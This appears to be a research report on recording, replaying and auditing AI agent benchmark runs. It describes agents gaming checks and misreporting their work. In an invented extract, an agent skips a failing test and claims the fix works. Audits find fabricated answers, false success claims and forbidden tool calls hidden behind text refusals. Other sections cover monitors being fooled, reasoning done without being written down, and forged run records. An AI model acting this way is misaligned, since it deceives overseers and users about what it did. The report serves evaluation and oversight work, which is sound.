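Some fields matter mainly when something goes wrong. Inspect records whether the evaluation code had uncommitted changes, in which case its version number doesn't fully identify the code that ran. It also lists any calls that a fallback model answered instead of the intended one.

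Records of long runs get large because the harness resends the growing transcript at every step. If each of 500 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final transcript has 500,000 tokens, but saving every request in full would mean storing about 125 million. Inspect now stores repeated messages once. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, this change and better compression make the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. To keep them all, users have to turn on full logging before the run.

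### A short extract

The extract below is invented. An agent has to fix how a shop's program rounds refunds, and it is near the end of its run.

| Step | Time | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 10:02:11 | Model call | Command to run all the tests (18,204 tokens in, 96 out) |
| 41 | 10:02:58 | Tool result | 212 tests passed, 1 failed (refund rounding) |
| 42 | 10:03:06 | Model call | Edit that makes the test program skip the refund test |
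| 42 | 10:03:07 | Tool result | One test file changed |
| 43 | 10:03:15 | Model call | Command to run all the tests |
| 43 | 10:04:01 | Tool result | 212 tests passed, 1 skipped |
| 44 | 10:04:09 | Model call | Final message: refund rounding is fixed and no tests fail |

A final-answer transcript would contain only the task and the message in the last row. Nothing in it would reveal the skipped test.

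| Question | Final-answer transcript | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent report? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it skip a failing test? | No | Yes |
| Was it about to run out of time? | No | Yes |
| Does the refund code work? | No | Yes, if someone tests the saved code |
| Why did it skip the test? | No | Perhaps, if the record includes the model's reasoning |
| Would it do the same next time? | No | No, this takes more runs |

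A transcript is enough to re-grade a short factual answer, but it is a poor basis for judging what an agent did with its tools. In one public set of results, Masters and colleagues found forbidden tool calls in about a fifth of the runs whose final text looked safe.

Some published logs fall between the two. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an interaction log, which has the prompts and responses visible to a person, from a runtime trace, which has the tool calls. In the example, an interaction log would show the skipped test only if the agent had mentioned it.

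### Four things called replay

People use "replay" for four operations, each of which repeats a different part of the original run.

| Operation | Harness | Model | Tools | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Re-grading | Not run | Not run | Not run | Runs again |
| Re-executing | Runs again | Saved responses | Saved results | Optional |
| Re-running | Runs again | Runs again | Run again | Runs again |

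The names of these operations don't reliably indicate what they do. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording and signing agent runs, in which "exact" replay reruns the agent on the same model weights. In a paper on the same system a month later, *NovaFabric* (2026), "exact" replay runs nothing and only reports whether the record contains what such a rerun would need.

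Reading back means going through the saved events in order. It needs only the record, makes no network calls and can't change anything. In the invented extract, it shows that the edit to the test file came after the refund test failed. It can't show events that the recorder missed.

Re-grading needs the saved output, a grader and usually the correct answer. If the grader runs tests, it also needs the agent's files and a working copy of the environment. Because the output stays the same, any change in the score comes from the grading. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, four grader models score the same saved answers. UK AISI's *inspect score* warns that Inspect's re-grading command runs code named in the log, so using it on a stranger's log is as risky as running a stranger's program.

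Operators can also repair results by re-grading saved runs. The grader in OpenClaw's *ClawBench* (2026), a different benchmark from the ClawBench described earlier, sometimes returned empty scores because of server faults. The team could send the saved runs to a grader model again without repeating the runs themselves. But if the task instructions were wrong, re-grading can't show what the agent would have done with the right ones.

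Re-executing means running the harness again while other software supplies the saved responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system in which this software computes a *hash* of each request, a short code that changes if any character of the request changes. If the hash matches that of a recorded request, the software returns the recorded response instead of calling the model. If the harness makes the same requests and ends in the same state, the record probably contains every input that mattered. Otherwise, something outside the record, such as the date or a random number, may have affected the run.

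Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, re-executed six recorded failures without any model calls and got identical results in 20 repetitions. They also used the failures to test changes to an agent's code, running the new code live and taking the other responses from the record. In all six cases, these tests failed the faulty code and passed the harmless changes. The model responses were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on long real runs.

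Tools make a run harder to re-execute. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's version saved the model's responses but called the tools live. It made no live model calls in ten scenarios, but only two ran to the end. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out a different problem with using saved tool results. If the agent makes a request it didn't make in the original run, there is no saved result to return, so the software needs a rule for such requests.

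Even a perfect re-execution doesn't show that the model would respond the same way again. It also doesn't show that the saved responses came from a model, because a carefully forged record would re-execute just as well.

AgentRewind combines saved and live steps. It restores the conversation and files from a chosen step without calling the model or the tools, then lets the agent continue live. Researchers could use this to test Shi and colleagues' explanation of why long runs split early, by restarting an agent before and after a suspected turning point. However, restoring files can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

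Re-running needs the most: the task, the inputs, the same version of the harness, an endpoint that still offers the model, and the money for another run. Inspect can export the settings from an old log and start a new evaluation with them, but the new run can't confirm or refute the old one. If an agent solves a task half the time, a genuine success will fail to repeat half the time. Many new runs can show whether a published success rate is plausible. *PACE* (2026) calls a run with new model calls "live replay", but reports it as a "non-deterministic replication", separately from replay of saved responses.

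### Why a fresh run on a hosted model differs

Random sampling and server load make repeated runs differ, and a long run has many steps at which a small difference can change the model's next action. A model that had a 99% chance of repeating its earlier action at each step would repeat all 200 steps of a run only 13% of the time.

Fixing the settings doesn't solve this on a hosted model. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a seed, the number that starts a random generator, doesn't guarantee an identical run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. It got exact repeats from a locally run model by using a fixed seed and handling one request at a time, but that isn't possible with a closed model.

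The model may also no longer be available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked the endpoint for eight model variants it had measured and found that the provider had withdrawn four of them a month after the measurements, so nobody can now repeat the study as designed.

A model's name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. GLM 5.1's score on OpenClaw fell from 0.79 to 0.33 within hours, after OpenRouter began sending requests for it to a different version. Upgrading OpenClaw's harness also raised every model's score, by 0.13 to 0.29. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* therefore recommends dating every measurement and treating the saved outputs rather than the ranking as the main result.

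### The rollout card

Masters and colleagues audited how 50 software projects handle failed runs. They propose a standard format for publishing run records, the *rollout card*, which combines the record with the reporting rules behind each published score and a list of what each score left out (the *drops manifest*).

The record is a folder of text files. One file describes the run and contains hashes of the saved data. The others list the events, the subtasks and which agent worked on each, the links between subtasks, any notes, and every change to the run's state. Software can only add to the list of changes, so a deletion appears as a new entry. Each reporting rule has a name, a version and settings, so a reader can apply it again.

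Suppose again that an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, fails 30 and crashes in 10. A card could include one rule that counts crashes as failures, giving 60%, and another that excludes them, giving 67%. The drops manifest for the 67% would show that the rule excluded the crashed runs. Both manifests would also show that the scores don't account for how long the runs took, so a reader interested in speed would know to go back to the record.

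The software can work out which fields a rule read. The person who wrote the rule may have to describe in plain words what was lost, such as "timing erased", and that description can be wrong.

Inspect's log format covers much of the same ground.

| | Rollout card | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Any harness that can write the format | Inspect, as it runs the evaluation |
| Failed runs | Recorded as changes of status | Errors, retries and limits for each run, with counts of scored and unscored runs |
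| How scores were calculated | A list of named reporting rules | The graders, their settings and the way repeats were combined |
| What each score left out | A drops manifest for each rule | No separate list |
| Corrections | New entries, with the old ones kept | A history of score changes, with author and reason |

For an operator who already uses Inspect, its log is enough for most re-grading and takes no extra work. The rollout card is more useful to readers who compare scores from different harnesses, because it shows what is missing. But it can't recover data that nobody saved. Of the 21 sets of cards that Masters and colleagues released, 11 contain full multi-step runs, and four contain only things like labels, partial logs and submissions.

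### Encrypted, redacted and missing records

Publishing a run record can also reveal the test's tasks and answers. If these end up in a future model's training data, that model's scores will mean less. HAL encrypts its records, which reduces this risk, but *CORE-Bench Hard* links to the decryption instructions, so encryption can't stop a company that sets out to get the tasks.

Records can also contain secrets. In an earlier Agents on Rails round, Muse Spark 1.2 began many of its runs by printing the computer's settings, which included the team's OpenRouter key. Dementyev and colleagues noticed the key in the records and removed it before publishing them. Their harness now removes known credentials from every file it saves, though it could still miss a password that the agent finds elsewhere.

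With a list of removals, readers at least know that something is missing. OpenClaw's record format includes one, and a rollout card records whether the published version is complete, redacted, restricted or only a summary. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system also signs a statement of what it removed and where. In a test, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless decoys in place. The signature doesn't show that the system found every secret, because the scanner can only find the kinds it was built to look for.

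The model's reasoning is often missing as well. Some providers return only a summary of it, or nothing. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) deliberately leave it out of their records because its form varies between providers, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Their system records the action the model proposed and what happened next. In the invented extract, such a record would show that the agent skipped the test, but not why.

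### Detecting a changed record

Outside teams that submit their own results usually supply the records too, and an ordinary log file is easy to edit. Inspect's tools for correcting a score keep the old value, but someone could edit the file directly without leaving a trace.

Bindschaedler and colleagues make such edits detectable by storing in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so changing entry 500 breaks its link with entry 501. Someone with the whole file could hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so the system also combines each batch of entries into a single hash and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. With batches of 100, they estimate this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

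They tested the method by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The linked hashes alone caught every change of order and nine of ten edits and deletions. These hashes missed only the change to the last entry, because no later entry pointed to it, but the batch hashes caught that change. Only the published hashes exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

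The recorder can't log an action that bypasses it. Nor can readers trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

Digital signatures also identify who vouches for a record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system signs each record and attaches a timestamp from an outside service. It detected all three kinds of tampering in the tests. But whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. On a scoreboard that accepts outside results, the key holder would often be the submitter, who has the most reason to change the record. The signature would then protect only against changes by other people.

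Trusted hardware could narrow this gap. In *remote attestation*, a chip signs a hash of the program it is running, so an outsider can check that the program matches a published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using this for the software that relays an agent's tool calls, which would make the recorder much harder to bypass. They haven't built it, and they warn that someone could still steal the attestation key or act outside the protected program.

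Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes two other approaches. In Notarized Agents, services sign receipts for the requests they receive from an agent. If a model's endpoint signed receipts, a submitter couldn't invent calls to it without the provider's help. The other approach uses cryptography to prove evaluation results without revealing the model's weights. Neither approach would fix a faulty task or a lenient grader.

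### Choosing which genuine runs to publish

A submitter can mislead readers without forging anything. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. If the submitter runs every task five times and publishes a successful run wherever there is one, the agent will appear to solve about 97% of the tasks. The submitter would be reporting pass@5 as pass@1, even though every record would be genuine and have a valid signature.

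Picking the best of several complete passes through the benchmark has a smaller effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as was typical in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the best of 20 passes will average about 2.8 points above the agent's true score. That could still change the order at the top of a board.

Benchmark designers can be selective too. OpenClaw chose its 19 public tasks from a pool of 40, partly so that they would reproduce a reference ranking of eight models, and left out three tasks because their rankings conflicted with it. Because of this selection, which OpenClaw discloses, the public tasks' agreement with the reference ranking is not evidence that the ranking is right.

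One remedy is to make submitters register every run before it starts and account for each one afterward. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system keeps a log, countersigned by independent witnesses, that can reveal the removal of a registered run but can't reveal a run that nobody registered. A submitter could therefore do the runs first, register only the good ones, and submit the old records. Registration works only if something outside the submitter's control, such as signed receipts from the endpoint, shows when each run took place.

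The operator can more simply make the runs itself, as Terminal-Bench did for version 2.1, or repeat a random sample of them. Suppose a submitter reports a 90% success rate and the operator re-runs 20 randomly chosen tasks, accepting the claim if at least 16 succeed. The operator will accept the claim about 96% of the time if the true rate is 90%, but only about 5% of the time if it is 60%. Smaller exaggerations take many more runs to catch. Telling a true 87% from a reported 90% could take about 1,000 runs, by the same kind of calculation that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used.

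## Checking agent behaviour from published records

Published run records let outsiders check whether a pass on a scoreboard should count. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) combined four checks: re-running the grader on the saved output, tracing where the answer came from, comparing the agent's final message with the outcome, and repeating the task five times. Only the last check requires new runs, and it can use existing ones if the scoreboard has already published several.

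### Auditing one pass

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to price stock options in one of two audited passes from Agents' Last Exam, both of which had a perfect score of 1.0. The grader awarded the pass again, and all 60 credited values appeared either in the output of commands the agent had run or in files it had read. The agent's closing message was accurate, and five new runs all scored 1.0.

In the other pass, GPT-5.6 Sol had to annotate a genetic variant. The grader reproduced this pass too, and the closing message matched the result. But the agent was supposed to compute the answer, and the value it got credit for already appeared in the task text. Five new runs scored 1.0, 1.0, 0, 1.0 and 0. The scoreboard gives both passes the same score, although the audit confirmed only the option-pricing one.

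To trace an answer, the audit software uses the correct answer, which the agent never saw, to identify the values that earned credit. It then searches for each value in the agent's command output, the inputs, and the text the agent typed. A value that appears in command output counts as computed. If a correct value has no visible source, a language model reads the record and votes three times on whether the agent did the work. The run fails this check only if most of the votes go against it and the task did not allow a direct answer.

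The check on the closing message uses the re-graded result instead of the published score. Otherwise an agent that did the work correctly but lost the point to a grading error would appear to have made a false claim. A model then separates serious false claims from minor ones, and only serious ones count against the run. A claim is serious if the agent reported the work as verified even though the work had a concrete defect, such as a missing file.

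The researchers put each repeat's score into one of three bands (pass, partial or fail) and require all five scores to be in the same band. They leave out runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, such as a dead virtual machine.

### Results on two scoreboards

Sediqin and colleagues applied the audit to five agents on Agents' Last Exam, all in the same harness. They repeated 50 tasks with every agent, and the original runs on those tasks included 84 passes. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they used public submissions from five agents on all 66 tasks. The submissions already included five runs per task, so the researchers treated the earliest as the recorded result.

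| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Left after re-grading | 50 | 156 |
| Left after re-grading and repeats | 34 | 90 |
| Left after all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |
| 95% interval | 15.0% to 32.6% | 35.2% to 49.5% |
| Lowest and highest agent | 7.7% and 40.0% | 10.5% and 57.4% |

Instability was the main reason agents lost passes on Terminal-Bench. For 68 of the 180 passes, the agent failed the same task in at least one other run. Claude Fable 5.1 lost 21 of its 43 passes this way. After all the checks, GPT-5.6 Sol kept 2 of its 19 passes, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept 27 of 47.

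Re-grading and tracing removed the most passes on Agents' Last Exam, and the reasons differed by agent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the tracing check on 12 of its 18 passes, compared with 3 of 20 for Claude Opus 5. Tracing flagged much less on Terminal-Bench, where many deliverables are programs and there are few answer values to copy or invent. Tracing also can't detect a program written only to satisfy the tests.

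False claims of success were common on both boards. On the 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that the researchers could re-grade, Opus 5 made 17 confirmed false claims and Sonnet 4.6 made 55. Of Sonnet's false claims, 29 were minor, typically a statement that every check had passed when the agent's own numbers fell short. On Terminal-Bench, newer versions made false claims less often. GPT-5.6 Sol reported success in 62.7% of its runs that failed on re-grading, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 31.4%.

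The researchers later repeated the audit on Agents' Last Exam with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 10 of the models' 49 passes cleared every check, so the problem persisted with newer models. Opus 5.5 rarely gave an answer without a visible source, but 12 of its 20 passes were on tasks where its repeated runs fell into different bands.

### How strict the audit is

Of the 84 passes, 19 cleared every check. Some of the other 65 may still be correct, because the audit counts a pass as failing a check if nobody could carry out the check. On Agents' Last Exam, this was the case for 11 of the 34 passes that failed re-grading and 9 of the 31 that failed tracing. Even if all 20 had cleared every check, the total would be 39 of 84, or 46%.

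The repeat check is also strict. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time, and ten times in a row only 35%, so the share of passes that survive the check depends on how many repeats the auditor chooses. A developer who plans to review the agent's work might reasonably accept an agent that fails the check.

The check is too lenient in one respect, because it compares the repeats with one another and not with the original score. It counts a pass by Gemini 3.6 Flash among the 19 even though all five repeats scored zero. Excluding that pass would reduce the total to 18 and leave none of Gemini's 13 passes in the count.

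Re-grading can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. On Terminal-Bench, 16 passes failed when the researchers re-graded them, and no failure became a pass. The grader's code was the same, so something else must have differed, such as the computer it ran on or the files it could read. For example, a saved folder may lack a program that was still running during the original tests. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with the reference solutions for half of the same tasks. Some of the 16 passes may therefore have been valid.

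Each agent had only 13 to 20 recorded runs on Agents' Last Exam, too few to rank them. Even the 95% intervals for Opus 5 and Gemini, the best and worst of the original five, overlap. The interval is 21.9% to 61.3% for Opus 5 and 1.4% to 33.3% for Gemini.

The repeat runs also gave inconsistent results. Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks and found that its score changed band on 25.3% of them. In a separate series on 50 of those tasks, with the same settings, its score changed band on 46.0%, or 23 tasks, compared with about 13 expected at the 25.3% rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the endpoint or the machines may have changed between the two series. The gap matters less for the headline result because it comes entirely from tasks that Sonnet had originally failed or partly completed. Of its 15 recorded passes, five changed band in each series.

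To find out what the tracing check misses, the researchers planted correct answers in runs that it had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs where the planted value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where a program in the run had written the value. An agent that writes a short script to print an invented number would therefore usually pass. The check's flags seem more reliable. The researchers reviewed all 63 flagged runs from Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and agreed with every verdict.

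### Language models as readers

Reading thousands of long records by hand would be too slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to search them. Kapoor and colleagues used a tool called Docent to search records from four of HAL's benchmarks. The researcher describes a behaviour in plain words, and a language model marks the runs that fit the description.

The team searched 1,634 records from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard for broken instructions, failed tool calls, recovery from errors, attempts to check a result, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts. In the search on the airline version of τ-bench, the team found the worked examples from the test that had invalidated one harness's results.

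The search also found actions that would have caused serious harm outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. An ordinary score does not show how bad such a failure is. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details on the way to a wrong answer. For someone choosing an agent to handle payments, that difference could matter more than a few points of accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that every agent scoreboard should include systematic analysis of its records.

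In over 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those failures may be weak evidence about the model, though an agent can get past an obstacle and then fail for another reason.

Agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Those that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Neither result shows that telling an agent to check its work would help that much, because stronger models may check more often and easier tasks may leave more time for checking. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

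To validate the tool, the team read a sample of the runs it had flagged. This shows how many flags are false alarms, but estimating how many cases the tool missed also requires reading some unflagged runs. Suppose a tool flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and 40 of the flags are right. If a person reads 100 of the other 950 runs and finds two more cases, there are probably about 19 among all the unflagged runs. The tool would then have caught 40 of about 59 cases, or 68%.

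The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar approach with its own model for detecting cheating. It revised the model several times to reduce false alarms, tested it on cases people had found by hand, and reported the resulting counts as lower limits.

### How often model readers are wrong

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tests whether language models can detect when an agent falsely claims success. In a typical case, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani used 9,876 public runs from the τ²-bench leaderboard, by agents built on eight model families. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success.

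Among failed runs, the rate of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% to 48% on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may discourage false claims, but only one set of tasks allowed it.

Five language models then read a sample of the records, with several versions of the instructions. Advani scored them with the AUC, the measure used in the flight-delay study. In this test, the AUC is the chance that a model rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification didn't help.

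The models seem to have relied heavily on tone. Three of them rated runs with confident closing messages as much more likely to be complete than runs in which the agent reported failure, whether or not the runs were actually complete. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and the other models in this test are older than today's leading ones, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

A much simpler program did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It counts words and pairs of words in the closing message and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false claims. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, a version that read only the list of actions scored 0.95, while the best language model scored 0.54.

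Advani also reports that if reviewers could read only 10% of runs, the simple program would lead them to 72% of the false successes and the best language model to 13%. That comparison is unfair to the language model, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of its test runs but about 7% of the simple program's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reading 10% of runs can uncover at most about 22% of the false successes. AUC scores are a better basis for comparison because they don't depend on the share of false successes, and the simple program still scores higher on them.

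The simple program also had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the language models received no such training. On AppWorld, the language models saw only which functions the agent had called, not what the functions returned, so they had little evidence to judge from. The program transferred poorly between types of task, scoring below 0.70 when it trained on airline tasks and was tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms, so Advani recommends it for choosing which runs a person should read.

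Language models do better when the question is narrower. Sediqin and colleagues designed their audit partly in response to Advani's results. Re-grading first establishes that a run failed, and a language model then judges only how serious the false claim is. The model's labels closely matched those of human annotators on the two agents they checked.

A reader's accuracy also depends on what the record contains. Dong and colleagues looked for successes that graders had wrongly marked as failures. When they removed the screenshots from their records, two model readers changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts, and each found only about half as many grading errors. But adding text can make a reader less accurate. In a simulated security test covered in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only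 the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

### New questions for old records

Researchers can also use published records to study questions that the original experimenters didn't ask. Masters and colleagues, who proposed the rollout card, did this with four public sets of results, without rerunning any agents.

One set of records came from GAP, a benchmark that gives agents harmful requests. The agent's written response was safe in 4,855 runs. In 1,002 of these (20.6%), the agent still made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of the 1,002 it also refused the request in its text. A safety score based only on the text would count all 1,002 runs as safe. The general point that safety in text doesn't carry over to tool calls wasn't new, since it is in GAP's title. The count doesn't measure the damage the forbidden calls caused.

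MAESTRO compares teams of agents that work together on software. Its failed runs used a median of 78,523 tokens, about seven times the 11,586 used by successful ones. They also contained nearly five times as many recorded operations. Masters and colleagues suggest that the extra work may come from coordinating several agents. But hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because agents tend to work longer on them and fail more often. Separating these explanations would require comparing successful and failed runs by the same team on the same task.

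Records of an agent that proves mathematical theorems show a similar pattern. All 44 attempts that took one step succeeded, compared with 74 of the 864 longer ones. The success rate was 27.4% for attempts of two or three steps and 7.6% for those of four to seven steps. Easy theorems take fewer steps, so these results don't show that a lower limit on steps would help.

The fourth set allows a more direct comparison because two versions of an agent worked on the same 20 crossword puzzles, and only one abandoned unpromising branches of its search. That version tried an average of 29 different actions per puzzle, compared with 49 for the other, and its average score was higher, at 0.44 compared with 0.32. In five puzzles, both versions got the same final score despite searching very differently, a difference that a table of scores would not show.

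These results are useful mainly as leads. Someone who searches old records for enough patterns will find some that arise by chance, so a surprising pattern needs to be confirmed in new runs. Masters and colleagues found that most public releases contain only the agents' final outputs, which limits opportunities for this work.

### Scores that the evidence can't settle

Sometimes a record is too incomplete to show whether a run succeeded. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) label such runs "unknown". They write a checklist of what must be true for each task to count as done, compare it with the saved evidence, and label the other runs as supported or contradicted passes.

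The score then becomes a range. If the evidence supports 60 of 100 passes, contradicts 20 and leaves 20 unknown, the score is at least 60% and at most 80%. To narrow this range, the operator has to save better evidence, because more runs of the same kind don't narrow it as they would a confidence interval.

| Benchmark | Published score | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, phone apps | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
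| AgentDojo, tasks with security attacks | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail, customer service | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld, personal apps | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB, small web tasks | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

AndroidWorld has the widest range because its records often lack the final state of the phone. Its published score could be right, but readers can't confirm it from the records. This result covers only 41 tasks, compared with 100 for each of the other benchmarks. The retail benchmark's evidence is nearly complete, but it contradicts part of the score because the grader sometimes accepted runs in which a required action had failed.

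AppWorld's score stays the same after the audit, which shows that a benchmark can save enough evidence to determine whether every run passed. The ranges still depend on the checklists. If a checklist omits a requirement, the audit can confirm a pass for a run that should have failed.

Verifying an outcome does not show how the agent reached it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) separately examines whether the result depended on target information that the agent acquired during the run. In the genetic-variant task, the grader could confirm that the answer was right, but only tracing showed that it matched a value in the task text.

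A scoreboard could publish unknown results alongside its passes and failures. *AgentEval* (2026), which describes a more recent audit system, also uses three labels and ranges. Reporting the Trust Layer's results this way would let readers distinguish a pass that failed a check from one that nobody could check.

### Intent and unwritten reasoning

A record can show that an agent's claim was false, but not whether the agent intended to deceive. An agent that misread a test result could leave the same record as one that deliberately misreported it. Sediqin and colleagues call a confirmed false claim a "lie", but explain that the term means only that the report was false. Likewise, their label "gamed" means that they found no traceable computation, not that the agent set out to cheat.

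The model's written reasoning sometimes helps, for instance when it contains a plan to copy an answer. But a model can also do part of the work without writing it down. A provider could later release written reasoning that it had withheld from customers, but no record format can preserve reasoning that was never written.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked monitorability in its tests of new models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues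 add that some have weakened faster than they expected.

In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was problems of about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

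This makes the Trust Layer's tracing results harder to interpret. Sediqin and colleagues classify most answers that fail tracing as fabricated, because the correct value appears in no command output or input. But the agent was not given the correct answer, and an invented number would rarely match it by luck unless there were only a few options. The value might have come from the model's training data or from a leak that the record missed, or the model might have worked it out without writing down the steps. As models get better at solving problems without writing down the steps, the check will probably flag more runs in which the agent did the work.

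An auditor can help separate these explanations by changing the numbers in the input files and running the agent again. If the agent gives the correct new answer, it must have worked it out somehow rather than recalled the old one, even if the record still contains no calculation.

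## What scoreboards leave out of real work

Even if an audit confirms every pass on a scoreboard, those passes come from tasks prepared for testing. The task description usually includes everything the agent needs, and nobody answers questions once the run starts. The software is freshly installed, a grader can judge the result, and deleting the container removes any damage. Few real jobs are like this. Most of these differences probably make agents look more reliable than they would be at work, but a few make them look less reliable.

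### Briefs, clients and clean starts

GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI released in September 2025, puts every necessary detail in the prompt. The research firm SemiAnalysis criticised this when it released its own test, GDPx, in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a GDPx task about a private equity fund buying most of a snack company, where the agent must find the facts in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of GDPx, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

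AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scatters the facts for multi-week projects across emails, Slack threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or delivered unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that appeared only when several sources were combined, and a reviewer could easily overlook those details too.

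The tasks in both results are also long and strictly graded, so neither result isolates the effect of scattered information. A cleaner test would give some agents the 2,000 files and others a brief containing the same facts. Still, most office jobs include gathering the facts, so a scoreboard whose tasks supply them probably overstates how often an agent would finish the whole job.

Agents would probably score higher if they had a client to ask. If a brief doesn't say which currency a report should use, an employee can send a message, but an agent on a board like Terminal-Bench has to guess. Anthropic's advice for Fable 5, quoted by Zvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was to pick a job of about a week and let the model interview the user for the specification. On a board without a client, an agent can't earn credit for asking a good question.

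Real clients also have preferences they never write down. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that most feedback on it has been negative. This is one writer's summary of early reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

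Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which each agent gets its own isolated set of customer records, inboxes and calendars. This clean start mostly helps the agent, since in a real office a colleague might change one of those records halfway through the job. But the agent also lacks anything an employee would have learned from last month's work, which can make some tasks harder.

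### Work that passes the tests but needs fixing

In August 2025, METR compared automatic grading with a judgement of whether a code change would be accepted into a software project. It took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness, with a working development environment for each task. It then graded the code with the maintainers' tests, which the agent couldn't see.

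The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, and none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests but still had other problems.

| Problem found by hand | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
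| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent's work was therefore useful but incomplete. METR's staff made these rough estimates, not the projects' maintainers.

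Four submissions, none of them acceptable, are too few to show how often passing code is unusable. The true share of acceptable submissions could still be as high as 53%, by the same calculation as for a short record without failures. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and a private script might need no documentation. The model is now old, so the study is better evidence that the two kinds of grading can disagree than of how large the gap is today.

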